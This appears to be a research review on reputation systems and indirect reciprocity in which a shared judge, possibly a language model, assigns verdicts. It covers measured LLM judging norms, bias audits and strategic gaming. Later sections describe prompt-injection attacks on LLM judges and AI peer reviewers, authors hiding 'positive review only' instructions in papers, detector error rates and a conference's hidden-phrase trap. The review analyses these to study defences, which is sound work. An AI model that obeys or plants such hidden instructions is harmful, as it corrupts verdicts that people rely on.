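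A judge can also save effort by giving the whole group one verdict, which the judge in Kawakatsu and colleagues' model bases on one random member. With public verdicts, a population made up only of discriminators can cooperate just as much this way as with individual verdicts. But in a large group, one person's conduct almost never decides the group's verdict, so the verdict barely separates defectors from cooperators, and defectors can benefit from the reputation that others earn. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that relying on stereotypes left populations open to invasion by defectors. They also found that people gradually stopped using stereotypes when all verdicts were public, but could get stuck with them when each group or person kept separate opinions.

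Nearly all of these models start with fixed groups. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) points out that real stereotypes may instead follow people's roles or how they seem to behave. Norms may also help create the groups. *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance* (2025) links a society's split into many factions to a variant of Stern Judging that condemns people in bad standing for refusing to cooperate with each other. Under that variant, an enemy's enemy is not necessarily a friend. A central judge might then prevent some divisions from forming, besides reducing favouritism between existing groups.

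### A judge who condemns every outsider

Some of Masuda's stable combinations produce complete agreement about reputations by excluding outsiders. Outsiders judge any group that refuses to cooperate with them as bad, and since every group refuses outsiders, every group always has a bad reputation with all the others. A member who refuses an outsider keeps a good reputation within their own group because the outsider's group is considered bad. These judgments lead to more refusals, which seem to confirm the judgments.

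In the harshest version, outsiders are in bad standing whatever they do. The judge then treats helping an outsider the same as refusing to, whoever does it, so helping outsiders is never worthwhile, however large the benefit. In milder versions, a group could regain its good standing by helping outsiders, but it would gain nothing because the others refuse to help outsiders without checking their standing.

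Cooperation continues within each group if b times the share of encounters within the group is greater than c. Everyone then earns that share of the payoff from full cooperation. With b = 5, c = 1, two equal groups and negligible errors, each person earns 2 instead of 4.

The damage is much less equal when one group is small. With random mixing and a minority of 10%, majority members still earn 3.6, only a tenth less than before. The minority cannot sustain cooperation by itself because the expected benefit of 0.5 is less than the cost of 1, so its members earn nothing. About 81% of all encounters still end in help, so the overall cooperation rate looks fairly healthy even though one person in ten never receives any help.

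Masuda's results also suggest that appeals to individual kindness would not change this, because no norm in the model makes both full cooperation and favouritism stable. Someone who starts helping outsiders gives something up and gets nothing back, and under some of these norms also loses their good reputation within their own group. The rules for judging people who refuse to help outsiders, and for judging the outside groups, have to change first. Separate groups would have to coordinate that change, whereas a shared judge could make it for everyone at once.

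## Do language models judge cooperation fairly and consistently?

A single language model could act as the shared judge for a whole population. But developers don't train language models to follow a particular norm for judging donors, so researchers have to measure which norm a model applies. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) did this for 21 models in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, then simulated populations whose members were judged by those norms. The newest of these models dates from February 2025, so the scores for individual models are out of date, but the reasons some norms worked better than others still hold.

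### How a model's answers become a norm

Pires and colleagues combined five wordings, nine settings and 16 first names to produce 43,200 prompts. Each prompt described a donor who either helped a recipient or refused, and gave the model's earlier opinion of the recipient as good or bad. The model had to call the donor "good" or "bad". Each name was typical of men or women and of one of four regions: the West, East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, and the Middle East and North Africa. The settings ranged from no context to a request for money to buy food, with the cost and benefit stated.

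A model's norm is its probability of giving a "good" verdict in each of the four possible situations. Each probability is the average of the model's valid answers in that situation. Perfect Stern Judging would be 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, in the same order as in this table of selected models.

| Model | Helped good recipient | Refused good recipient | Helped bad recipient | Refused bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
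| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 3% | 62% | 70% |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 3% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% |

The models largely agreed about conduct towards people in good standing. All except Llama 2 7B approved at least 84% of the time when someone helped such a person and at most 25% of the time when someone refused to.

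Most models approved of helping people in bad standing, but approval of refusing to help them ranged from 1% to 84% across models. This puts most models between Image Scoring, which condemns the refusal, and Simple Standing, which accepts it. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging, which accepts the refusal and also condemns helping people in bad standing. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B approved of only 1% of refusals to help them.

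Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to give a verdict, mostly when the donor had refused to help or the setting was vague. Pires and colleagues left these answers out, so the averages for those two models cover only the cases they judged. Anyone using such a model as a judge would need a rule for what happens to a person's reputation when it gives no verdict.

### How much cooperation the norms support

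The simulated populations had 100 people and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. Each attempt to help had a 1% chance of failing, and each assessment had a 1% chance of being mistaken. People copied successful strategies and occasionally switched to a random one. Under public assessment, the long-run share of encounters that ended in help was about 96% for Stern Judging, 75% for Simple Standing, 51% for Image Scoring and 24% for Shunning. For most models' norms, it was between 50% and 75%. Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced the most cooperation of any model's. The norms of Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro also supported a lot of cooperation, though neither matched any of the four familiar norms.

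Most of these judges give people enough reason to help those in good standing. Even under Gemini 2.0 Flash, which approved of 25% of refusals to help good people, discriminators resist a few defectors at any b/c above about 1.4. Llama 2 7B is the exception because it approved of so many refusals that discriminators would need a b/c above about 6.8 to resist defectors, so its norm supports no cooperation at a b/c of 5.

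The models differ more in how they treat unconditional cooperators, who differ from discriminators only in that they also help people in bad standing. Helping such a person costs c but may earn a better verdict than refusing. When nearly everyone discriminates, a good reputation is worth b, so at b/c = 5 helping is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good verdict by more than about 21 percentage points. By this report's calculation from the published norms, helping raises that chance by 82 points under Claude 3.5 Haiku, 31 under GPT-4o, 22 under Grok 2 and 15 under DeepSeek R1. Under Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, refusing is more likely to earn a good verdict.

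Unconditional cooperators are harmful only because they also help defectors. Under Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, they spread until discriminators make up only about 25% of the population, and defectors earn more once that share falls below about 21%. In a population of 100, four or five people changing strategy can be enough to reach that threshold, which fits the moderate level of cooperation in the simulation.

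GPT-4o's norm resembled Simple Standing but supported little cooperation, which Pires and colleagues attribute to its approval of 20% of refusals to help good people. These approvals make it harder for a population to escape defection. Discriminators have to reach about 26% of the population before they earn more than defectors, compared with 21% under a judge who never approves of such refusals. The simulation counts the time a population spends stuck in defection, so cooperation can be low even though discriminators who are already common can resist defectors under GPT-4o's norm at any b/c above about 1.3.

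The ranking reversed when people formed separate opinions. Llama 3.3 70B's norm then produced almost no cooperation, for the same reason that private Stern Judging fails. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm still produced a moderate amount, because a donor's reputation under it depends mainly on whether the donor helped, and people can agree about that even when they disagree about the recipient.

This seems to conflict with Radzvilavicius and colleagues' finding that only Simple Standing supports stable cooperation under private assessment. The results probably differ because Radzvilavicius and colleagues looked for stable mixes of strategies, whereas Pires and colleagues averaged cooperation over populations that keep changing. Image Scoring can produce a fair amount of cooperation on average without the mix of strategies ever becoming stable.

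### Does the verdict depend on who is involved?

Averaged across all 21 models, a woman who refused to help a man was more likely than average to get a good verdict, and a man who refused to help a woman was less likely. Verdicts barely changed when both people had the same gender. Verdicts also varied with the regions associated with the names, especially when the donor and recipient came from different regions. In their supplement, Pires and colleagues put the largest gender and regional differences at almost 10%, apparently meaning percentage points.

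Differences of this size would not threaten cooperation at b/c = 5. Suppose a judge condemns 2% of right conduct by one half of the population and 12% by the other half, and clears 2% of wrong conduct by either half. The disadvantaged half would need a b/c of only 1.16 to keep helping, but would earn about 13% less than the other half.

The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the differences were largest when donors refused to help, and people rarely refuse anyone in a population of discriminators with an accurate judge. A judge that is harsher on refusals to help women would mainly give donors a stronger reason to help women than men. If the judge wrongly cleared 2% of refusals to help women and 12% of refusals to help men, people would help only women when b/c was between about 1.04 and 1.16. Above that range, they would help both.

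These figures are averages over many models, so they may hide larger biases in individual models. The regional results are also based on only four names per region.

More recent studies find gender differences in the same direction. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,270 accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where users vote on who is at fault. The researchers created versions of each account that varied the genders of the narrator and the other person. Four models, including GPT-5 mini, then judged whether the narrator was to blame.

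Switching one person's gender changed 5.2% to 19.1% of verdicts, depending on the model. Of those changes, 64% to 73% favoured women. The other person's gender mattered more than the narrator's. Making the other person a woman multiplied the odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2.

These odds ratios make the bias sound larger than it would be for a population, because most accounts got the same verdict whatever the genders. After subtracting the changes that favoured men from those that favoured women, the net shift was 1.7% to 5.2% of all comparisons. Part of the effect came from romantic relationships, where changing one person's gender turns a different-sex couple into a same-sex couple or the reverse. Among clearly non-romantic conflicts, making the other person a woman multiplied the odds of blame by about 2.1 to 4.2.

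In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) also found that models favoured non-binary people most and disfavoured men when judging the fairness of 14,850 matched sentences.

The size of the gender bias varies greatly between current models. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.5 gave an average of 1.04 for abusing a woman and 6.10 for abusing a man. Claude Fable 5 gave 4.79 and 5.06. Six of the ten models rated abusing a man as more acceptable. This scenario is very different from ordinary decisions about whom to help, so the gaps are weak evidence of how large the bias would be in a reputation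 system.

The models without a gender gap in that study would not necessarily make better judges. DeepSeek V4-Flash fully accepted all four acts, while Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot fully rejected them. A shared judge who gives everyone the same verdict treats all groups equally but cannot distinguish good behavior from bad, so cooperation fails.

Hiring is closer to what a shared judge does, because the model assesses people whom others may then reject. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how 14 models treated matched applications. Among OpenAI's models, White candidates had an advantage of 2.12 percentage points in 2023, Black candidates had an advantage of 0.61 points in 2024, and the racial gap had disappeared by 2026. A 2.12-point gap in the chance of a good reputation would lower someone's payoff by about 0.11 per round at b = 5, or roughly 3% of what people earn under an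 accurate judge.

Switching models may not help people whom most models misjudge. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases across language models to unequal rates of systemic exclusion in hiring.

Like the Airbnb findings, these comparisons don't show which verdicts were wrong, so they can't give the judge's error rate for each group. Measuring those rates would require checking the model's verdicts against reliable human assessments of the same conduct.

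### Different answers from the same judge

The setting affected verdicts more than names did. When the prompt described a concrete request and spelled out the costs and benefits, the models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing someone in bad standing than when the request was vague. This may be reasonable, since refusing to buy someone food is worse than refusing an unspecified favour. But a discriminator would refuse both requests and could lose a good reputation for refusing the concrete one.

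Models can also give different answers to the same text. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge 150 conflicts five times in each gender version, and between 7% and 10% of its verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same text. Some of the changes they observed when they swapped genders may therefore be random. Random changes should favour men as often as women, so the net shift is a better measure of bias than the total number of changes.

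If a platform asks the model once and publishes the verdict, this inconsistency only adds random error, which cooperation tolerates well. But if everyone asks separately, two people can get opposite verdicts about the same donor. Assessment is then private even though everyone uses the same model, and Stern Judging fails.

A provider can also change the judge without telling anyone. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade essays, found that models differed widely in severity and that providers made unannounced changes. One model disappeared partway through the study. In a reputation system, an update could suddenly change what counts as good conduct. A discriminator who refused to cooperate with a defector would have had a 1% chance of approval from Llama 3.1 8B and an 83% chance from Llama 3.3 70B.

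Bias audits have a similar problem. According to *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit's design can affect its results about as much as demographic bias does. A small gap in a single audit, in either direction, is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat people elsewhere.

### Can instructions change the norm?

Pires and colleagues tried adding one of four instructions to the prompts for four models:

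- **Motivation:** consider that the verdict can affect whether others help, and that the goal is to maximise cooperation.
- **Signalling:** consider whether the verdict clearly rewards cooperation and discourages refusal.
- **Empathising:** consider what you would have done in the donor's place.
- **Universalisation:** consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged as you do.

The table shows how often each model approved of donors who met someone in bad standing. The first figure is for helping and the second for refusing.

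| Instruction | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 70% | 100% / 53% | 61% / 1% | 100% / 21% |
| Motivation | 87% / 44% | 100% / 48% | 83% / 0% | 100% / 15% |
| Signalling | 64% / 30% | 100% / 37% | 32% / 0% | 100% / 15% |
| Empathising | 61% / 68% | 100% / 84% | 31% / 0% | 100% / 14% |
| Universalisation | 47% / 43% | 100% / 47% | 1% / 0% | 100% / 15% |

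Asking the models to maximize cooperation moved all four towards Image Scoring, which can reduce cooperation when everyone relies on the same judge. Without this instruction, Gemini 1.5 Pro was slightly more likely to approve of refusing bad people than of helping them, so discriminators had nothing to gain by helping everyone. With it, helping bad people raised the chance of a good verdict by 43 percentage points, about twice the increase that unconditional cooperators need to spread at b/c = 5. The instruction makes more sense under private assessment, where Image Scoring did best.

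Signalling made every model less willing to approve of refusals. The other two instructions had less predictable effects. Empathising moved Phi-4 towards Simple Standing but made Llama 3.1 8B much harsher. Universalisation led Llama 3.1 8B to condemn almost everyone, including 98% of donors who helped someone in good standing. That model's discriminating power fell to about 0.02, so cooperation would need a b/c above 50.

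More specific guidance may work better. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in late 2025 on a game in which three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool. They found mathematically that, under the most successful norms, a player in good standing is right to refuse to contribute when one of the other two is in bad standing.

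Given only a description of the game, both models judged much as Image Scoring would. This doesn't fit the trend towards Simple Standing in newer models, although the different game and wording may explain the difference. Wei and colleagues then added either a summary of successful two-player norms or a statement that refusing can be a legitimate way to deter exploitation. Either addition made the models more willing to approve of refusals, mainly when both other players were in bad standing. When only one was, the models still approved less than half the time.

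This work is the closest to a replication, as nobody appears to have rerun the original 43,200 prompts on newer models. Neither study tested the simplest instruction, which is to write out all four Stern Judging verdicts and require the model to follow them. A platform that did this might not need the model to make moral judgments. The model could report whether the donor helped, and ordinary software could look up the recipient's standing and apply the rule.

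### What if people don't accept the verdict?

The simulation assumes that everyone consults the same model and fully adopts its verdict. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have hardly tested whether people do this when judging cooperation.

Cooperation can survive even if many people ignore the judge's verdicts. Suppose only a fraction a of the population acts on them, and the rest decide whom to help for unrelated reasons. A good reputation is then worth ab instead of b, so helping benefits the helper when b/c is above 1/[a(1 − u − v)]. With b/c = 5 and error rates u and v of 2% each, a has to exceed about 21%. This calculation holds a fixed, but people might stop following the judge if those who ignored it did better.

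People who trust their own opinions of others may also lose their good reputations. If someone agrees with the judge about recipients only half the time, a judge who follows Stern Judging approves of about half of that person's actions, even if they mean well. Under Image Scoring, their reputation would depend only on how often they helped.

Acceptance may also depend on what the model recommends. Bolzoni and Capraro cite an experiment in which AI advice to be generous made people more generous, but advice to be selfish had no detectable effect. They also cite evidence that people stop deferring to AI moral advice when its justification is obviously implausible. If people accepted good verdicts but ignored half of the bad ones, someone in bad standing would still receive help half the time. Good standing would then bring only b/2 more than bad standing, and with 2% errors the required b/c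 would double from 1.04 to 2.08. Both defectors and people wrongly judged bad would lose less help.

A platform can also hide people with poor scores, so that nobody gets the chance to help them. The verdict then takes effect largely regardless of whether anyone believes it, which makes the assumption of complete adoption more realistic.

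## What happens when people game the judge?

Someone who knows what a judge looks at can game the judge, even one who would refuse a bribe. The judge gains nothing and may never find out, so the usual defences against bribery don't help. A higher salary raises the price of a bribe but doesn't make the judge harder to trick, and an audit for corruption will find nothing because the judge is honest.

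The cost of a fake reputation, m, is then the effort or money the trick takes. It may be high for the person who invents the trick and almost zero for those who copy it.

People game the judge when they change what it sees without changing their conduct, for instance by making a refusal look like help. Someone who helps strangers only to earn a good verdict has adapted to the judge but isn't gaming it, because they still give up c to provide the recipient with b, which is the behaviour the judge is meant to encourage.

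*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), draws the same line between manipulation and changes that really improve a person's quality.

Many cases fall between manipulation and real improvement. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018) treat preparation courses for university entrance tests as manipulation because the courses teach test-taking strategies, but acknowledge that students also learn some of the content.

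### How a judge can plan for gaming

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled gaming as a contest between a jury and a contestant. The jury publishes its rule, and the contestant reads it and can then change the features the jury will see. Changing them reduces the contestant's payoff, so it is worthwhile only if acceptance adds more than the change takes away. The jury wants its verdict to match the contestant's original features, so it has to anticipate the contestant's response when it chooses the rule.

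Their example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, which predicts success at school well until parents start buying books just to get their children in. Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with at least 50 books, and a place is worth the price of 100 books to every family. If the school requires 50 books, everyone gets in, because even a family with none will buy 50. If it requires 149, a family with 50 will buy the 99 more it needs, but a family with 49 won't, because the 100 more it needs would cost as much as the place is worth. The school then admits exactly the pupils it wants.

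A judge who knows what gaming costs people can therefore allow for it. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as they do with books, but showed that learning one is computationally intractable for costs in general. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were rough.

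Raising the threshold doesn't prevent gaming that takes no money or effort. If parents could simply type a number of books into a form, they could meet any threshold. The school could keep its rule secret instead, but Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

### What a stricter bar costs honest people

With the bar at 149, a family with 50 books buys 99 more to get a place worth the price of 100, so nearly all the benefit of the place is spent on books that nobody reads. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost that deserving people must pay to be accepted. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, this burden always increases when a judge becomes more accurate by raising the bar to allow for gaming.

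A judge could accept some gaming to reduce what honest people have to spend. If the bar were 120 books, a family with 50 would have to buy only 70 more, but families with 21 to 49 would also buy enough books to get in.

The burden is often unequal. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If each extra point costs everyone the same, the gap between the two groups' burdens grows as lenders require higher scores. The calculation doesn't show how much anyone spent on improving their score.

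Even if two groups start with the same features, gaming may be harder for one of them. Hu and colleagues studied a judge who must apply the same rule to both. Suppose a place at the school is worth 100 books to richer families but only 40 to poorer ones, because the same money matters more to them. The right bar is 149 books for the richer families and 89 for the poorer ones. With a single bar of 120, the school admits richer families who started with as few as 21 books and rejects poorer families who started with as many as 80. Hu and colleagues proved that any sensible rule wrongly accepts only members of the advantaged group and wrongly rejects only members of the disadvantaged one.

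Subsidies for the disadvantaged group can backfire. Suppose the school sets the bar at 89 books to avoid missing any deserving pupil. A charity then pays a third of the price of books for poorer families, so a place becomes worth 60 books to them. The school can now raise the bar to 109 without losing any deserving poor pupil. A poorer family with 80 books used to buy 9 at full price and now has to buy 29 at two thirds of the price. Richer families also have to buy more. Only the school gains, because it can now turn away richer families with fewer than ten books. Hu and colleagues proved that a subsidy can leave both groups worse off.

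A reputation system could impose a similar burden by requiring donors to prove they helped. If the proof costs p, an honest donation costs c + p instead of c. People who can't afford the proof get a bad verdict even though they helped.

### How strict should a judge be?

A stricter judge clears fewer people who have done wrong (v falls) but condemns more who have done right (u rises). Strictness helps against ordinary defectors only if v falls by more than u rises, because the incentive to help depends on the sum of the two. It helps against a free trick if each percentage point added to u reduces the trick's success rate by more than 1 − c/b points, which is 0.8 points when b/c = 5.

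Suppose a detector catches a share t of the people who use a free trick that otherwise always works, and wrongly flags a share f of honest people. Everyone it flags gets a bad verdict. With b/c = 5 and a judge who otherwise makes 2% errors, the trick stops paying when

1 − t < 0.784(1 − f).

A detector with no false alarms has to catch only about 22% of attempts. One that flags 20% of honest people has to catch about 37%, and honest people lose a fifth of their income.

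### How easily can people manipulate language models?

People who use language models as judges worry about prompt injection, in which someone places text in the material under assessment to influence the verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 review of the field, gives some of the highest success rates for such attacks.

According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, one kind of manipulation succeeded every time against three small open models. A commercial judging service run by Alibaba resisted ordinary attempts, but a more elaborate attempt raised its average subscores from about 1.5 to over 6.

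Small models like these are a poor guide to the best current ones, and results vary widely even among models of similar age. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's robustness depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions.

Several studies have tested whether AI reviewers of scientific papers can be manipulated. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers submitted to two leading machine-learning conferences. Simple hidden instructions raised low-scoring papers to acceptance level in a substantial fraction of cases, though the effect differed sharply between model families. In *SafeReview* (2026), manipulation raised the average rating from 5.72 to 7.33. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking raised its ratings by 4.26 points, while the most resistant reviewer raised them by only 0.31.

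AI reviewers sometimes notice the manipulation. One system in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) noticed it in 8 of 50 papers and treated most of these cases as serious ethical violations. The researchers think the model benefited from receiving pictures of the pages as well as their text, since the hidden passages did not show up in the pictures.

A judge who gives consistent verdicts may still be easy to manipulate. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that language models usually repeated their verdicts when asked again, but often reversed them when someone challenged them, especially if the challenger claimed authority. An appeals process for people the judge has wrongly condemned could therefore also help defectors overturn correct verdicts against them.

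### Do defences protect honest people too?

The simplest defence is to warn the model. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) tested a warning to ignore concealed instructions and judge only scientific merit. The warning reduced the success rate of manipulation by at most 5 percentage points in susceptible models, and it also lowered the scores of honest papers by 2.8 to 4.1 points.

A detector can also screen the material before the judge sees it. *LongPIBench* (2026) compared nine detectors on synthetic tasks, including paper review. The first two columns of figures in the table are its error rates for paper review. The payoffs come from applying those rates to the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, assuming the trick is free and always works unless the detector catches it.

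| Detector | Honest papers flagged | Manipulated papers missed | Honest payoff | Gamer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0% | 34% | 3.92 | 1.70 |
| Prompt Guard | 4% | 62% | 3.76 | 3.10 |
| Attention Tracker | 43% | 3% | 2.23 | 0.15 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% | 0% | 0.98 | 0 |
| DeBERTa, EVD | 0% | 100% | 3.92 | 5.00 |
| DataSentinel, DistilBERT, KAD | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Four of the nine detectors would keep gamers from spreading, but two of those four would also seriously harm honest people. Prompt Guard 2 would leave honest people with a quarter of what they would otherwise earn. The three detectors that flagged everything would put everyone in bad standing.

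A detector's success on one task doesn't carry over to another. On email summarising, PIShield missed 85% of manipulations and Prompt Guard missed 98%. At those rates, gaming the judge would be worthwhile with either detector.

False alarms are just as unpredictable. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran detectors on harmless data returned by software tools and found false alarm rates from 0% to over 90%. One detector flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 66.9% of the harmless outputs in one set of tests, so a low false alarm rate on web pages doesn't guarantee a low rate on tool outputs.

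Some detectors miss most manipulations even when their operators accept a few false alarms. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), detectors set to flag 1% of harmless inputs caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of manipulations. Under the assumptions used for the table, a detector with that false alarm rate would have to catch about 22% to remove the net benefit of gaming the judge.

Checking suspicious cases twice seems more promising. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) used a cheap language model to screen legal contracts and a more capable one to recheck whatever the first flagged. Together they caught 90% of manipulations with no false alarms. The second check mattered most for harmless text addressed to a machine, which the cheap model alone wrongly flagged 80% of the time. With only 60 contracts for each type of manipulation, the test could have missed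 a low rate of false alarms.

Developers can also train the judge to resist manipulation. *SafeReview* trained a reviewer against manipulations that kept adapting to it. The trained reviewer withstood all three sets of attackers better than two comparison systems did, and the researchers report that it still treated legitimate papers fairly.

### Concealed instructions in scientific papers

Authors have already tried to game AI judges in peer review, where researchers assess one another's papers before a journal or conference accepts them. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review) contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favorably. The instructions came from authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. Smithsonian Magazine describes a separate count by *Nature*, which found 18 such papers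 with authors from 44 institutions.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) also found 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Lin regards this as a lower bound, because authors could have added instructions to the version they submitted for review and removed them before posting the paper publicly. Some authors said they had only meant to catch reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin finds this hard to believe, because all the instructions asked for praise, and a neutral instruction would have caught those reviewers just as well.

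Conference organisers soon made rules against the practice. In July 2025, ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, added a statement to its *Publication Ethics* page calling it scientific misconduct. The organisers compare it to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. They had found a handful of cases among papers already accepted for that year's conference, but did not reject them because the event was about a week away.

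ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, went further for 2026. If a hidden instruction produces a favourable AI-written review, the organisers treat it as collusion and hold both the author and the reviewer responsible, even though the reviewer may not know the instruction exists. The rule gives reviewers a reason to read the paper themselves.

The penalties have also become harsher. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* rules for 2026, a hidden instruction in one paper is grounds for rejecting all of its authors' submissions, even if some authors didn't know about it. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues urge research group leaders to watch their co-authors closely. The rule strengthens the deterrent by making co-authors police one another, but it can also punish people who did nothing wrong.

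Conferences differ on how much reviewers may use AI. For its 2026 conference, ICML let some reviewers use language models to understand a paper or polish their writing, but forbade all reviewers to ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. AAAI, a general AI conference, instead gave every paper an official AI review alongside the human ones. According to Lin, the AI reviews contained no scores and people made the final decisions, so an author who fooled the AI would gain less. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the reviews cost less than a dollar per paper and that survey respondents preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, though this preference doesn't show that the reviews resist manipulation.

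### When organisers use the same trick

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how ICML's organisers also used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who used language models. For each paper, they chose two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction telling any language model to include both in its review. If a reviewer pasted the model's answer into the review form, the phrases would reveal it.

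The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The organisers rejected 497 papers as a result. A person checked every case, and the organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. Reviewers who knew about the trap could easily avoid it, and news of it was public for most of the review period, so it probably caught only the most careless.

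The trap works because language models are gullible, and developers who fix that weakness to protect honest reviewing will also disable the trap.

Hidden-text traps can also cast suspicion on innocent authors. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a third machine-learning conference, used a similar trap in 2026. One reviewer, Sören Auer, found the hidden text in a paper and initially rejected the paper because he thought the authors were trying to manipulate him. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who never asked might not have known this.

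### Would these tricks destroy cooperation?

The highest success rates for manipulating language models are well above the 78.4% at which a free trick spreads at b/c = 5. Agarwal and colleagues found that most models followed ICML's hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. But a model that follows an instruction to include two harmless phrases might not follow one to change its verdict, and a higher rating doesn't always turn a rejection into an acceptance. Reviewing a paper is also quite different from judging whether one person helped another.

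Peer review also assigns several reviewers to each paper, a protection that a single shared judge would lack. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an estimate by Pangram, which sells AI detection, that 21% of ICLR's 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI. Papers received about four reviews each. If the AI-written reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers would have had at least one, but only about 0.2% would have had four. Nearly every paper with a concealed instruction would therefore have had at least one reviewer the instruction couldn't influence. The estimate is uncertain, and ICLR describes the accuracy of such detectors as far from perfect.

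A shared judge is also easier to game than the published rates suggest if people can try again after a bad verdict. A trick that works 40% of the time has a 78.4% chance of working at least once in three attempts, which is exactly the threshold, and an 87% chance in four. Letting honest people try again as well would raise the threshold only to about 80%.

Average success rates also understate the danger because people copy the tricks that work. If nine tricks each work 20% of the time and a tenth works 90% of the time, the average is only 27%, but the tenth will spread. When everyone relies on the same judge, anyone who learns that trick can use it.

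Penalties can compensate for weak detection if the detector is better than chance. The best detector in *From Detection to Decision* caught 12.5% of manipulations and flagged 1% of harmless inputs. With that detector and b/c = 5, a trick that otherwise always worked would stop being worthwhile if everyone flagged also lost about 4.3 units, slightly more than an honest person earns in a round. With the worst detector, which caught only 0.9% of manipulations, no penalty would help, because it would fall more often on honest people than on gamers.

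Tricks do seem to spread by copying. Seven of the 18 papers that Lin found contained instructions with identical wording.

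## What keeps a shared judge honest, and what if it cannot be trusted?

A judge can make mistakes, sell verdicts, treat one group unfairly or fall for tricks, and no single safeguard deals with all of these. Some safeguards reduce one failure but worsen another. For example, adding a strict second judge prevents most undeserved good verdicts but nearly doubles the number of undeserved bad ones.

### Adding more judges

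In Radzvilavicius and colleagues' model, a committee of Q members broadcasts "good" only if more than a fraction q of them approve. A committee of two can be strict and require both votes, or tolerant and require only one. In the simulations, the best committee for every norm had more than one member, but a committee of two could usually produce as much cooperation as any larger one.

A second member lets the committee choose which kind of mistake it mostly makes, but doesn't make its verdicts more informative. If each member independently errs 2% of the time, a strict pair approves right conduct with probability 0.98² and wrong conduct with probability 0.02². The difference, the pair's discriminating power, is 0.96, the same as for a tolerant pair or a single judge with the same error rate. A strict pair condemns about 4% of right conduct and clears almost no wrong conduct, while a tolerant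 pair does the reverse.

That choice matters most under Image Scoring and Shunning, where a discriminator who refuses to help someone in bad standing also falls into bad standing. With a single judge who errs 2% of the time, only half of a population of discriminators would be in good standing. If two judges watch the same encounters, a tolerant pair raises that share to 99% and a strict pair lowers it to 1%. Stern Judging and Simple Standing don't have this problem, and strict committees did best under those norms. Radzvilavicius and colleagues attribute this to strict committees keeping deliberate defectors in check.

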